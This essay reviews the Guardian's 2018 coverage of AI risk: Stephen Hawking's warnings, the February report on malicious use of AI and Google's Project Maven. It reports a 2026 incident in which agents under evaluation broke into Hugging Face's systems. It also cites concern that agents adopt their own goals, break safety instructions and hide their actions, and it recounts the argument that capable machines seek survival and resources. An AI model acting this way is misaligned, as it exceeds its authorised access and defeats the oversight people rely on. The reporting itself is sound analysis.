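# The Guardian's coverage of AI risk in 2018

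## What had Stephen Hawking warned about AI, and what was recalled when he died?

The Guardian is a left-of-centre British daily newspaper, founded in Manchester in 1821 and now based in London. Its free website has a large readership abroad. In 2018 it covered the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might do several times.

The term AI risk covers any serious harm from AI. Some of it was already present in 2018, such as software that made biased decisions about people. Another category was malicious use, the deliberate use of AI to do harm. People also worried about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time and which the press often calls killer robots. The most extreme category was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The physicist Stephen Hawking became famous for warning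 about existential risk from AI, though he spoke about most of the other risks too.

Most of what people called AI in 2018 was machine learning, in which engineers built software by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Such programs could recognise faces and speech, translate passably between the major languages and beat the best human players at the board game Go. Each did little beyond its own task, and none could hold a long, sensible conversation or write a sizeable working program from a description in plain English. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work, was a research goal, and researchers disagreed widely about how far off it was.

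Four episodes make up the year's story:

- **February 2018:** a group of researchers publishes a report on criminal, political and military misuse of AI.
- **14 March 2018:** Stephen Hawking dies.
- **March to June 2018:** Google employees revolt against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI.
- **July 2018:** the Guardian runs an essay by Oscar Schwartz that accuses the press of getting AI wrong.

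What follows about the Guardian's own articles rests on what other publications report of them.

### The warnings, 2014 to 2017

Hawking was a Cambridge cosmologist known among physicists for discovering that black holes should give off radiation, and to the public for his 1988 bestseller, *A Brief History of Time*. He did no research on AI. His public warnings about it began in May 2014 with an article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*. The headline named only him, but three other scientists also signed the article: Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The occasion for the article was *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film about a superintelligent machine.

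Hawking and his three co-authors wrote that armies were already considering autonomous weapons. Later, AI might bring both great wealth and great dislocation to the economy. Later still, machines might outwit financial markets and political leaders and invent weapons that people could not understand. They argued that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all. They complained that hardly anybody outside four small non-profit institutes was working on the problem. One of these institutes was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, whose advisory board included Hawking, Russell and Tegmark, as Moss (2014) noted on the website of the university's philosophy faculty.

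Hawking's best-known warning about AI came from an interview about his speech equipment. Motor neurone disease had left him dependent on a computer to talk, and in December 2014 he was trying a new system from Intel, with software that learned to predict his next word. When asked about it, he turned to AI in general. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he called the primitive forms built so far very useful, but warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Such a machine, he thought, would redesign itself faster and faster, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

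An open letter followed about six weeks later. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates it to 11 January 2015 and puts Hawking among the first signatories, along with more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. Thousands more people signed later. The text, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is much milder than the BBC sentence. It refers to reaping benefits and avoiding "potential pitfalls", calls for research on making AI systems do what people want, and does not mention extinction.

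That July Hawking also joined some 1,000 AI and robotics researchers in calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The Guardian covered the call, and Hawking and r/Science AMAs (2015) link to its report in *Science AMA Series*. According to the same document, readers of the discussion site Reddit posted questions for Hawking on 27 July, he chose the ones he felt able to answer, and the moderators posted his replies in October.

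Those replies are the most careful statement of his position. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) collects the ones about AI. One reader, who taught AI, complained of having what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation" with students. They arrived believing in evil robots, but the teacher thought the real trouble was complicated code behaving unpredictably. Hawking agreed that "media often misrepresent what is actually said", and added, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He explained that a person building a hydroelectric dam has nothing against ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley, the ants drown. When another reader asked about jobs, he replied that everyone could live in luxury if the owners of the machines shared the wealth, but that so far the trend was in the other direction.

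On 19 October 2016 Hawking spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* includes the full text. He said AI might help to end disease and poverty and to repair some of the damage that industry had done to nature. He said it would also bring autonomous weapons, economic disruption and new ways for the few to oppress the many, and might one day develop "a will of its own" in conflict with ours. Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking hailed a new AI research centre as 'crucial to the* credits the Guardian for its main quotation, that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", so the paper reported this speech too. Hawking also wrote for the Guardian around that time. According to BRICS Magazine's *The Starman*,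 his column was about the widening gap between elites and everyone else, and blamed much of it on factory automation.

Hawking kept warning about AI until a few months before his death. In November 2017, *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence* (Price, 2017) reported an interview with the magazine *Wired* in which he expected AI to become a new form of life that outperforms humans and eventually replaces them. *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill* (Detrick, 2017) covered a speech he gave within days at a technology conference in Lisbon, where he said that success in AI might be the best or the worst event in the history of civilisation, and that nobody knew which. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Hawking seems to have been more certain about how powerful future machines would be than about what they would do with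 that power.

### The argument and its disputed steps

Put together, these statements make an argument in three steps.

The first is that nothing in physics limits intelligence to the human level. Brains are arrangements of particles that carry out computations, and no known law prevents other arrangements from computing better. In Cambridge, Hawking said he believed that a computer can in principle achieve whatever a biological brain can. People who think that human understanding involves more than computation reject this. But the claim is weaker than it sounds, and so harder to refute, because it requires a machine only to do the work, not to be conscious, and it sets no date. When a recent AI graduate told him on Reddit that a machine able to threaten humanity seemed nowhere near, Hawking did not argue. He said that he was talking about the distant future, that AI researchers had no consensus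 on timing, and that readers should distrust anyone who was sure such a machine would or would not arrive in their lifetime.

The second step is self-improvement. The article in The Independent credits the idea to the mathematician Irving Good, who described it in 1965. Once an AI is better than people at designing AI, it designs a better successor, which does the same, until machines are further above us than we are above snails. This is the weakest part of the argument because it assumes that each round of improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep the process going. If the remaining problems get harder faster than the designers improve, progress slows down instead of exploding, and Hawking gave no evidence about which would happen. In The Independent, an explosive transition "is possible", and on Reddit he said we "may" face one. But people remembered his unhedged statement to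 the BBC that full AI "would take off on its own".

The BBC contrasted Hawking's view with that of Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed that people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time". Their views were closer than the contrast suggests. Carpenter thought that full AI was a long way off but would arrive within the next few decades. He expected a good result, but admitted that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or destroy us.

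The third step concerns goals. A biologist on Reddit objected that living things fight over resources because natural selection made them that way, and a designed machine has no such history. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could have any goal, but he borrowed an argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that a machine is more likely to reach its goal, whatever it is, if it survives and has plenty of resources. A very capable machine would therefore tend to pursue both, and people might lose the resources it took. An essay in Skeptic magazine doubted that malevolence would emerge in a machine unless somebody designed it in. This objection doesn't apply to Hawking's Reddit answers, which don't assume malevolence. It is a stronger objection to the Cambridge speech, where a machine with "a will of its own" sounds much like the film robots that Hawking had dismissed a year earlier.

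This last step doesn't explain why the builders would fail to give the machine the right goals. Hawking said only that working out how to do so might take decades, and that people should start before somebody switched the machine on. This plainly doesn't prove that AI will destroy us, but it is quite a good argument for paying some researchers to study the problem. Hawking called for more research in the 2014 article, the open letter and the 2016 speech.

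### What the obituaries recalled

Hawking died at home in Cambridge early on 14 March 2018, aged 76. Roger Penrose, the mathematician whose methods Hawking had built on in the 1960s, wrote the Guardian's obituary. *Stephen Hawking, Famed Physicist, Dies at 76* (Stone, 2018) reports that a family spokesperson told the Guardian and the Associated Press of his death, and WHYY's *Stephen Hawking, who awed both scientists and the public, dies* took the family's statement from the Guardian. The details these two articles took from the Guardian concern the death itself, so they don't show whether the paper's tributes mentioned AI.

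Elsewhere, the formal obituaries mostly left out Hawking's warnings about AI. The New York Times' long obituary, *Stephen Hawking Dies at 76; His Mind Roamed the Cosmos*, does not mention AI, though it covers a wheelchair crash, the Dallas Cowboys cheerleaders and the wisdom of contacting extraterrestrials. It also quotes a 2007 warning that nuclear war or an engineered virus might wipe out life on Earth, and a Guardian interview about his disbelief in heaven. The Los Angeles Times' *Stephen Hawking, who redefined the view of the universe for scientists and* (2018) does not mention AI either. Nor does the University of Cambridge's official notice, *Professor Stephen Hawking 1942* (2018), although the university had published his speech on AI less than 18 months before.

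Three tributes from physicists did not mention AI either. In the Centre for Theoretical Cosmology's *Professor Stephen Hawking 1942-2018* (2018), former students added a preface to the official text. Physics Today's *Stephen Hawking (1942–2018)* (2018) collected memories from thirteen colleagues and friends. *Stephen William Hawking* (Page, 2018) was an obituary by a former collaborator, published in August. On the website of the American broadcaster PBS, *Stephen Hawking, explorer of the universe, dead at 76* (Akpan, 2018) gave AI half a sentence, next to the search for alien life.

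Round-ups of Hawking's statements also included AI. In *Stephen Hawking's Most Provocative Moments, From Evil Aliens to Black Hole Wagers*, written for *National Geographic*, Greshko (2018) gave AI its own section after those on bets and aliens. The section opens with the BBC sentence and mentions that critics had called such talk scare tactics. CORDIS's *Trending Science*, from the European Union's research news service, is a similar round-up and files AI under topics beyond his expertise. Greshko also quoted hopeful words from the Guardian's report of the 2016 speech, about the huge potential benefits of creating intelligence.

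The obituaries' silence is understandable, since Hawking's papers were about gravity and the early universe, and the people who wrote about him at length were mostly writing about those. But it meant that readers saw his view of AI as one item in a list of startling opinions, without his reasoning.

### A physicist as oracle

Some who wrote about Hawking that week thought the press should never have made so much of these opinions. Clark (2018), in *New Scientist*'s *A brief history of Stephen Hawking*, recalled that people consulted him for "oracular pronouncements" on time travel, Middle Eastern politics and "nefarious robots", and regretted that his celebrity had overshadowed his science. Slashdot's *A Brief History of Stephen Hawking* reproduces the passage about "oracular pronouncements". The New York Times obituary similarly described reporters treating Hawking like "a rolling Delphic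 Oracle".

The criticism carries most weight coming from Martin Rees, the astronomer royal, who had known Hawking since they were students. Paying tribute in *Stephen Hawking*, Rees (2018) names intelligent machines among the topics on which Hawking drew "exaggerated attention" despite having no special expertise. Rees added that Hawking sometimes appeared at media events with a script written by the promoters of causes about which he may have had mixed feelings. An article in Scientific American later argued that being seen as a seer disturbed Hawking, but that he also helped to build the myth.

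The obvious reply to Rees is that Hawking spoke about AI alongside experts in the field. He wrote his first article on the subject with Russell, who knew the field as well as anybody. All three founders of the AI company DeepMind signed the open letter, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, leading figures in machine learning. On Reddit, Hawking credited the source of his argument. Rees had also signed the letter, so his complaint was evidently about the attention Hawking got, not about taking the danger seriously.

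This reply works for the article and the letter, but it is much weaker for the BBC interview, where Hawking spoke for himself and went further than the letter. A researcher could sign the letter's request for more work on reliable AI without believing that the human race was in danger. The press preferred the interview. Ingham, who had heard Hawking in Lisbon, wrote in a tribute, *Stephen Hawking*, that the headlines were full of doom and the reality was more complex.

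### The posthumous book

Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out in October 2018, and one of its chapters asks whether AI will outsmart us. Newspapers quoted passages that he had used before. The Washington Times (2018) quoted two from extracts in the *Sunday Times*: that AI could develop a will of its own in conflict with ours, and that the real risk is competence, not malice. The first is almost word for word from his 2016 Cambridge speech and the second from his 2015 Reddit answers, so the book contains both the looser and the more careful versions of his argument.

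This time, not all the coverage led with AI. De Haldevang's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* led with a forecast that genetically engineered superhumans would take over from everybody else. The Washington Times did lead with AI and told its readers that intelligent machines would "soon rule", but neither passage it quoted supports "soon".

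## What did the February report on malicious uses of AI predict, and was it right?

Three weeks before Hawking died, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which examined what criminals, terrorists and oppressive governments could do with machine learning as it already was, or soon would be. Their warning was more down-to-earth than Hawking's, which was about what machines cleverer than people might do some day.

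The report began as a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, titled "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute chaired it with Shahar Avin of CSER, the Cambridge centre that Hawking advised. On the first day, specialists in AI, drones, computer security and counter-terrorism discussed possible attacks and defences. On the second, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and practical. A year of research and drafting followed. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions. Three worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, including Dario Amodei, who now runs its rival Anthropic.

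The report covered only technology that already existed, at least as a laboratory demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. It was also limited to cases where someone used or tampered with that technology to undermine someone else's security. This excluded accidents, biased algorithms, mass unemployment, laboratories that cut corners on safety to beat each other, and loss of control, where an AI system does harm that nobody intended. AGI fell outside the main scope, though the conclusion briefly describes hypothetical, very capable systems that an attacker could give new goals.

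### How the argument works

Brundage and colleagues start from six properties of AI:

- It is dual use, meaning that it has both peaceful and harmful applications. A program that finds flaws in software is as useful to a burglar as to the owner.
- It is efficient and scalable. Once trained, a program can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and extra computers or copies will do more of it.
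- It can exceed human ability, as it had in chess and Go.
- It can increase anonymity and psychological distance. An assassin who sends an autonomous weapon need not be present or look at the victim.
- It spreads quickly, because researchers publish their methods and often their code, and others reproduce new algorithms within days or weeks.
- It has unsolved weaknesses of its own. Changing a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign can make a program take it for something else, though any person would still see a stop sign.

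The report predicted three changes based on these. One is that existing threats expand, and the report's main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to extract money or passwords. Ordinary phishing sends the same crude message to huge numbers of people. Spear phishing uses a message written for one victim, which works much better, but someone skilled has to research the victim and write convincingly. If software does both, more criminals can use spear phishing and each can send far more of it, including to people who were previously not worth the effort. The attacker may not even need to speak the victim's language.

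AI also makes new threats possible. Software was learning to imitate strangers' voices, which few people can do, and AI could steer every drone in a swarm too large for a team of human pilots. Anyone who relies on AI is also exposed to its weaknesses. If one server directs a whole fleet of vehicles, a single successful attack can make them all fail at once.

The last predicted change is to the typical attack. Attackers have usually had to choose between reaching many people and picking their victims carefully. Cheap automation weakens that trade-off, so the report predicted that attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace, and would exploit flaws in AI systems more often.

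This argument is mostly about costs, and it is good but incomplete, because defenders' costs fall too. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged this, citing spam filters, and did not claim to know whether attackers or defenders would come out ahead. They expected that people would be harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking. But much of what they predicted holds only if nobody builds adequate defences, so the report is a sensible warning but hard to judge as a forecast.

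The report illustrates digital, physical and political threats with short stories. In the first, the administrator of a security robot clicks on an advertisement for model trains, which an AI system has chosen using her online profile, and the criminals behind it steal her password. In the second, a cleaning robot joins identical machines at a ministry in Berlin, recognises the finance minister and explodes. In the third, the police arrest a man for planning a protest because a computer has flagged him as a threat. The authors said these were not "definitive forecasts".

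The report's four recommendations are mild by comparison. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take dual use seriously, let it influence what they work on, and alert the right people when they foresee a harmful application. The field should borrow methods from computer security, such as red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. More kinds of people should join the discussion. The bolder ideas appear only as questions for research, such as whether AI researchers should delay publishing some results, and whether companies could let customers use a powerful system through a central service without handing over a copy. These questions were awkward in 2018 because the field prided itself on openness.

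### One report, many headlines

The Guardian's story, by Alex Hern, carried the headline "Growth of AI could boost cybercrime and security threats, report warns". That is close to the report's own wording, which is full of "may" and "could", although it leaves out political threats, a third of the report's subject. The university's press office, rather than the newspaper, exaggerated the research. The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* described a "clear and present danger" and said the authors forecast rapid growth in cybercrime over the next decade.

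The BBC's *AI ripe for exploitation, experts warn* introduced its examples as ways in which AI could turn "rogue". In every example a person misuses the technology, so the word suggested a disobedient machine, which the report had left out. The AFP news agency's story, which ran in BusinessWorld as *Security experts raise the alarm over 'malicious use' of AI tech*, opened with dictators, criminals and terrorists, retold the story of the cleaning robot, and mentioned that Hawking had signed a petition against killer robots. Reuters was drier, at least in Voice of America's *Artificial Intelligence Poses Risks of Misuse by Hackers, Researchers Say*. ITPro's *Hackers could 'weaponise AI', with devastating consequences* was more excitable. Metz (2018), in the New York Times, began with a camera drone that follows its owner. It had the best headline, "Good News: A.I. Is Getting Cheaper. That's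 Also Bad News", which summarises the report's argument about costs.

Reuters said the report had 25 authors, and DW's *Researchers warn of malicious use of AI* (2018) repeated that figure, but the report's title page lists 26.

News outlets gave different time horizons for the same predictions. Reuters said five years, AFP said five to ten, and the BBC printed both, the shorter from Avin and the longer from another author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Five years is the figure in the report's statement of scope. "Five to ten" comes from a remark by Ó hÉigeartaigh in the Cambridge press release, though it has some basis in the report, since one chapter looks at a "medium term" of five years and more.

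The outlets also disagreed about what the report recommended. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) condensed its four recommendations into three, while Gizmodo Australia listed five, adding one about ethical frameworks. Those were differences in presentation, but Reuters made a real mistake when it said the report recommended regulating AI as a dual-use technology. The report asked researchers to bear dual use in mind. It was wary of regulation, telling policymakers not to impede research without good reason and citing export controls on cryptography as an approach that AI policy should perhaps avoid.

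### Hacking and fraud

In February 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, only of demonstrations by well-meaning researchers, such as a system that wrote tailored tweets to lure people into clicking a link. Eight years later *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. Much of this comes from security analyses by the AI companies themselves. The companies can see what their own customers do, but not what attackers do with models that run on the attackers' own computers, so the analyses are better evidence that such attacks happen than of how many there are.

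Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view. It judged that AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of hacking more effective and efficient up to 2027, according to ADS's *Report warns AI threats increasing cyber risk* (2025).

The prediction about voices came true almost exactly. Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why synthetic speech could not become indistinguishable from real speech. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Fraudsters have used cloned voices and faked video to trick executives into transferring millions, and ordinary people into sending smaller sums to someone they thought was a relative. Nobody knows how common this fraud is, partly because victims are too embarrassed to report it.

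Hacking without human help was slower to arrive. The February report said that AI tools might ultimately outdo human hackers, "though perhaps not for some time". In early 2026 AI could help at many stages of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long one alone, according to the same safety report, which TechInformed covered in *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. There is no public record of anything like the February report's most lurid digital scenario, in which ransomware uses exploits discovered by AI to infect hundreds of millions of devices.

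In 2018 Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company High-Tech Bridge, told Gizmodo that he saw no substantial risk from AI in the digital world for at least five years. He said that hackers succeeded because organisations neglected basic security, and that hackers could not usually afford the long investment that AI development required. He was fairly accurate about timing, since the five years ended in early 2023, only months after the release of ChatGPT, and most of the evidence above is later than that. His argument about cost was a poor guide, and the report's point about how fast AI spreads was a better one, because criminals never had to develop the technology themselves. Technology companies paid for the development, and many of the tools for faking voices and pictures are now cheap or free and need no expertise.

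Strictly speaking, this does not make the report late. It assessed which technologies were plausible within five years, without claiming that criminals would be using them by then. But readers who took "within five years" as a deadline, as the news stories encouraged them to, would have been disappointed in 2023 and much less so in 2026.

### Drones and robots

The forecasts about physical attacks are the hardest to judge. The report predicted that autonomy would allow one person to launch many drones at once, or to send one after a particular person using facial recognition. Islamic State was already attacking from the air with cheap hobby drones when the report came out, but people were controlling them, so more attacks of that kind would be little evidence that the prediction was right.

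Bengio and colleagues do not list attacks with drones or robots among their main kinds of malicious use. This is weak evidence either way about the prediction, because they deal with general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and the agents built on them, and a drone that hunts for a face needs only a narrow program of a sort that existed in 2018. The cleaning-robot assassination has not happened, as far as is publicly known. Whether terrorists and criminals have gained much from autonomy remains unclear, so that part of the forecast can't yet be judged.

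### Fake video and propaganda

Brundage and colleagues expected realistic fake videos of politicians, propaganda tailored to each voter, and so much false information that the truth would be hard to find. The technology they described has since arrived. In 2018 they thought that methods of authenticating video were still ahead of methods of forging it, but that lead has largely gone. Bengio and colleagues report that people often do no better than chance at spotting deepfakes, and that detection software performs about 50% worse on deepfakes in circulation than on the standard tests.

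The 2018 report anticipated deepfakes but not who most of their victims would be. One study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and they overwhelmingly target women and girls. In a survey across ten countries, 2.2% of respondents said that somebody had made fake intimate images of them. The report does mention pornographic deepfakes, which had appeared on Reddit while it was being written, but mainly as an early sign that people might stop believing video evidence, and it overlooks the harm they were already doing to the people shown in them.

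Critics of the political forecasts think the fear of AI disinformation was overblown. They argue that people could always produce lies easily, and that AI helps less with the harder task of getting anybody to notice a lie and change their mind because of it. Bengio and colleagues give this view some support. They found manipulation with AI to be real but not widespread, and they cite theoretical work and simulations in which the cost of distribution and the difficulty of persuasion limit its effect. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had itself acknowledged that propaganda works without AI, and that nobody knew how far political bots changed opinions.

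The counterargument is that AI has become good at persuasion as well as mass production. In one experiment, talking to an AI system shifted people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for talking to another person. Longer and more personal conversations seem to persuade more, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to AI. A campaign run through private chats would also be much harder to observe than a widely shared fake video.

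These are fair points, but they mostly concern what could happen. Results on trivia may not apply to politics, and people in an experiment have agreed to pay attention. On elections, the critics have had the stronger case so far. Outsiders can hardly check the forecast about surveillance in authoritarian states, because a government that uses software to help decide whom to arrest has little reason to publish the software's error rate.

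### The response, and what the authors left out

Brundage and colleagues expected that developers and regulators would increasingly restrict access to powerful systems as their dual use became obvious, and this prediction has held up well. In 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners while it assessed the model's capabilities, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models because of what they could do in cyberattacks. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public in July. However, restricting harmful uses can also slow the development of tools that find software flaws before attackers do, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* points out.

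The report's largest gap within its own subject was biology. Brundage and colleagues suggested that AI researchers might learn from biologists' experience with dual-use research, but did not make biological attack one of their domains. By 2025 several AI companies were adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is still uncertain how much AI raises the danger, since making such a weapon takes more than instructions.

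By contrast, the February report deliberately left out loss of control, a choice that looked reasonable in 2018. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) treats the breach as a case of agents pursuing a goal that their developers had not intended. Kolochenko would have recognised the panel's immediate lesson that people had neglected basic security. The panel was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

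## Why did Google's work on Project Maven become a story about AI risk?

Two weeks after Brundage and colleagues published their warning, the public learned that Google was helping the American military search drone video with machine learning. Although no criminal was involved and the software only marked objects for a human analyst to review, critics saw an AI risk because they thought software that finds targets for people would end up choosing the targets itself. Thousands of these critics worked for Google, so the company could hardly dismiss them as ignorant about technology.

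### What the software did

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Engineers trained a program on many images in which people had labelled the objects, and the program then marked similar objects in new video. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, the first version was to recognise 38 classes of object, chosen for the war against Islamic State. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, hoped each analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon", but he also said people and computers together would make weapon systems better at detecting objects, so he plainly did not think of Maven as separate from weapons.

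Project Maven's early software was poor. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. In Manson's account, special forces in Somalia found the first algorithms so useless that they disconnected them. During a raid, a later version detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

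### From disclosure to retreat

Google won its share of the work on Project Maven in September 2017 and did not publicize it. The Intercept first reported that the contract ran through another company, ECS Federal. Many Google employees heard about the project only in late February 2018, when somebody described it on an internal mailing list.

On 6 March, Conger and Cameron broke the story on the technology site Gizmodo in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google told them it was supplying TensorFlow, its free machine-learning toolkit, for use on unclassified data. It said the technology flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". The Pentagon would not discuss its contractors.

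Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) disclosed the staff's protest letter in the New York Times on 4 April. Their article, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed it, including dozens of senior engineers. The employees wanted Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel Maven and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". A spokesman replied that most of the signatories had signed before the company could explain the project, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Employees kept signing despite the explanation. Gizmodo (2018) counted nearly 4,000 signatures in May, and Jacobin (2018) nearly 5,000 in early June.

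Gizmodo also revealed in May that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest. Jacobin and *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) both wrote of "dozens". The lower figure is more trustworthy, since Gizmodo had talked to several of the people who were leaving and The Intercept reported a similar number. Besides objecting to the drone work, the employees said that executives had become more secretive and less willing to listen, and that a promised ethics policy had not appeared. A dozen people is a tiny fraction of Google's workforce, but Gizmodo knew of no earlier mass resignation there over a business decision.

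On 31 May, leaked emails damaged Google's account of the deal. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) revealed that a member of the defence sales team had put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months. The same employee wrote that spending would reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, though the sentence could also refer to the Pentagon's whole budget for Maven. Either way, Greene had understated the contract's value. The sales team also linked Maven to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, which offered much more business.

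Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, wrote another email in the same exchange. The New York Times published part of it first, and Quartz took a longer extract from Gizmodo. Li was pleased about the contract and wanted to publicise it as ordinary cloud computing, but to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". She feared that journalists would say Google was secretly building AI weapons, and reminded her colleagues of Elon Musk's remark about AI causing a third world war. She wrote this in September 2017, so Google's managers had known for more than five months that the press would probably treat Maven as a story about dangerous AI.

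Greene announced on 1 June that Google would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. Gizmodo was again the first to report this. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes a passage saying Greene told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. That is a commercial reason, not an admission that the critics were right. The Intercept (2018) noted that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

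Six days later, Google published seven principles for its work on AI and a list of applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, other technologies meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

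These rules may not have excluded Maven. A program that marks trucks is not itself a weapon, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many human decisions come between marking a truck and firing a missile. Peter Asaro, a media scholar at The New School who had helped to organise academics against Maven, also found the wording on surveillance too vague. In Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*, he pointed out that countries dispute the norms on espionage and drone surveillance, and said that Google's conduct would matter more than its statements.

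### The argument in the Guardian

The Guardian had been publishing warnings about autonomous weapons for a decade. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against them, told a House of Lords committee that his first public warning appeared in the paper in 2007. On 16 May 2018, two weeks before Google backed down, the Guardian ran *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped*, an opinion article by Lucy Suchman, Lilly Irani (a former Google employee) and Peter Asaro. Stanford University's page credits only Asaro, but the text uses "we", and the same three academics wrote the open letter on which it draws.

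The article's first argument is about trust. People all over the world have given Google their messages, photographs and location data, and Suchman, Irani and Asaro thought that a company in this position should not help one country dominate others militarily. They wanted Google to end the contract, promise not to turn personal data into a weapon or support autonomous weapons, and back an international treaty banning such weapons. Their point about personal data was weak, because they wrote only that Google's AI was "potentially" built in part on it, which is not evidence that Maven used any.

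The *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gives the clearest account of how Maven could lead to autonomous weapons. It argues that as the software improves, commanders will come to rely on it, and checking its results will begin to seem a waste of time. The Pentagon already planned to install image analysis on the drones themselves, including armed ones. After that, the letter argues, it is "a short step" to letting a drone kill without human supervision. By late June, 1,179 people had signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

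The letter also makes an argument that does not depend on autonomy. American forces had killed people because their movements, seen from the air, resembled those of militants, without knowing what those people had done. Software that recognises people and vehicles more accurately does not make such a strike more justified. I think this is the harder argument for Google to answer, because having a human analyst review each image does not address it.

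Google also had defenders. In the New York Times article *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google*, Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi (2018) suggested that better analysis of drone video might spare civilians by helping operators recognise terrorists. They added that the Pentagon would carry on with AI whether or not Google took part, and that China was investing heavily in military AI. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, argued that technology companies and the armed forces had common interests and that the leading companies would inevitably become involved in war.

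Few people on either side defended autonomous weapons. The New York Times reported that Jeff Dean, who oversaw all of Google's AI work, said in May 2018 that he had signed a letter against them. Google and its critics disagreed about whether Maven would lead to such weapons.

Journalists could cover Maven as a question of conscience or as part of a contest with China, and British coverage of AI tended to divide along similar lines. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, a study of eight months of AI coverage in six outlets, Brennen and Nielsen found that left-leaning outlets emphasised ethics and discrimination, while right-leaning ones emphasised economics and geopolitics. The Guardian's opinion article focused on ethics.

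### Were the critics right about Maven?

Maven carried on without Google, as its defenders had predicted. Kraus reports that the military kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020. The data company Palantir built the platform that became the Maven Smart System, and the army began testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American officers used Maven to pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, as many as 267 in one day. In 2026 Maven reportedly supported the American war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president.

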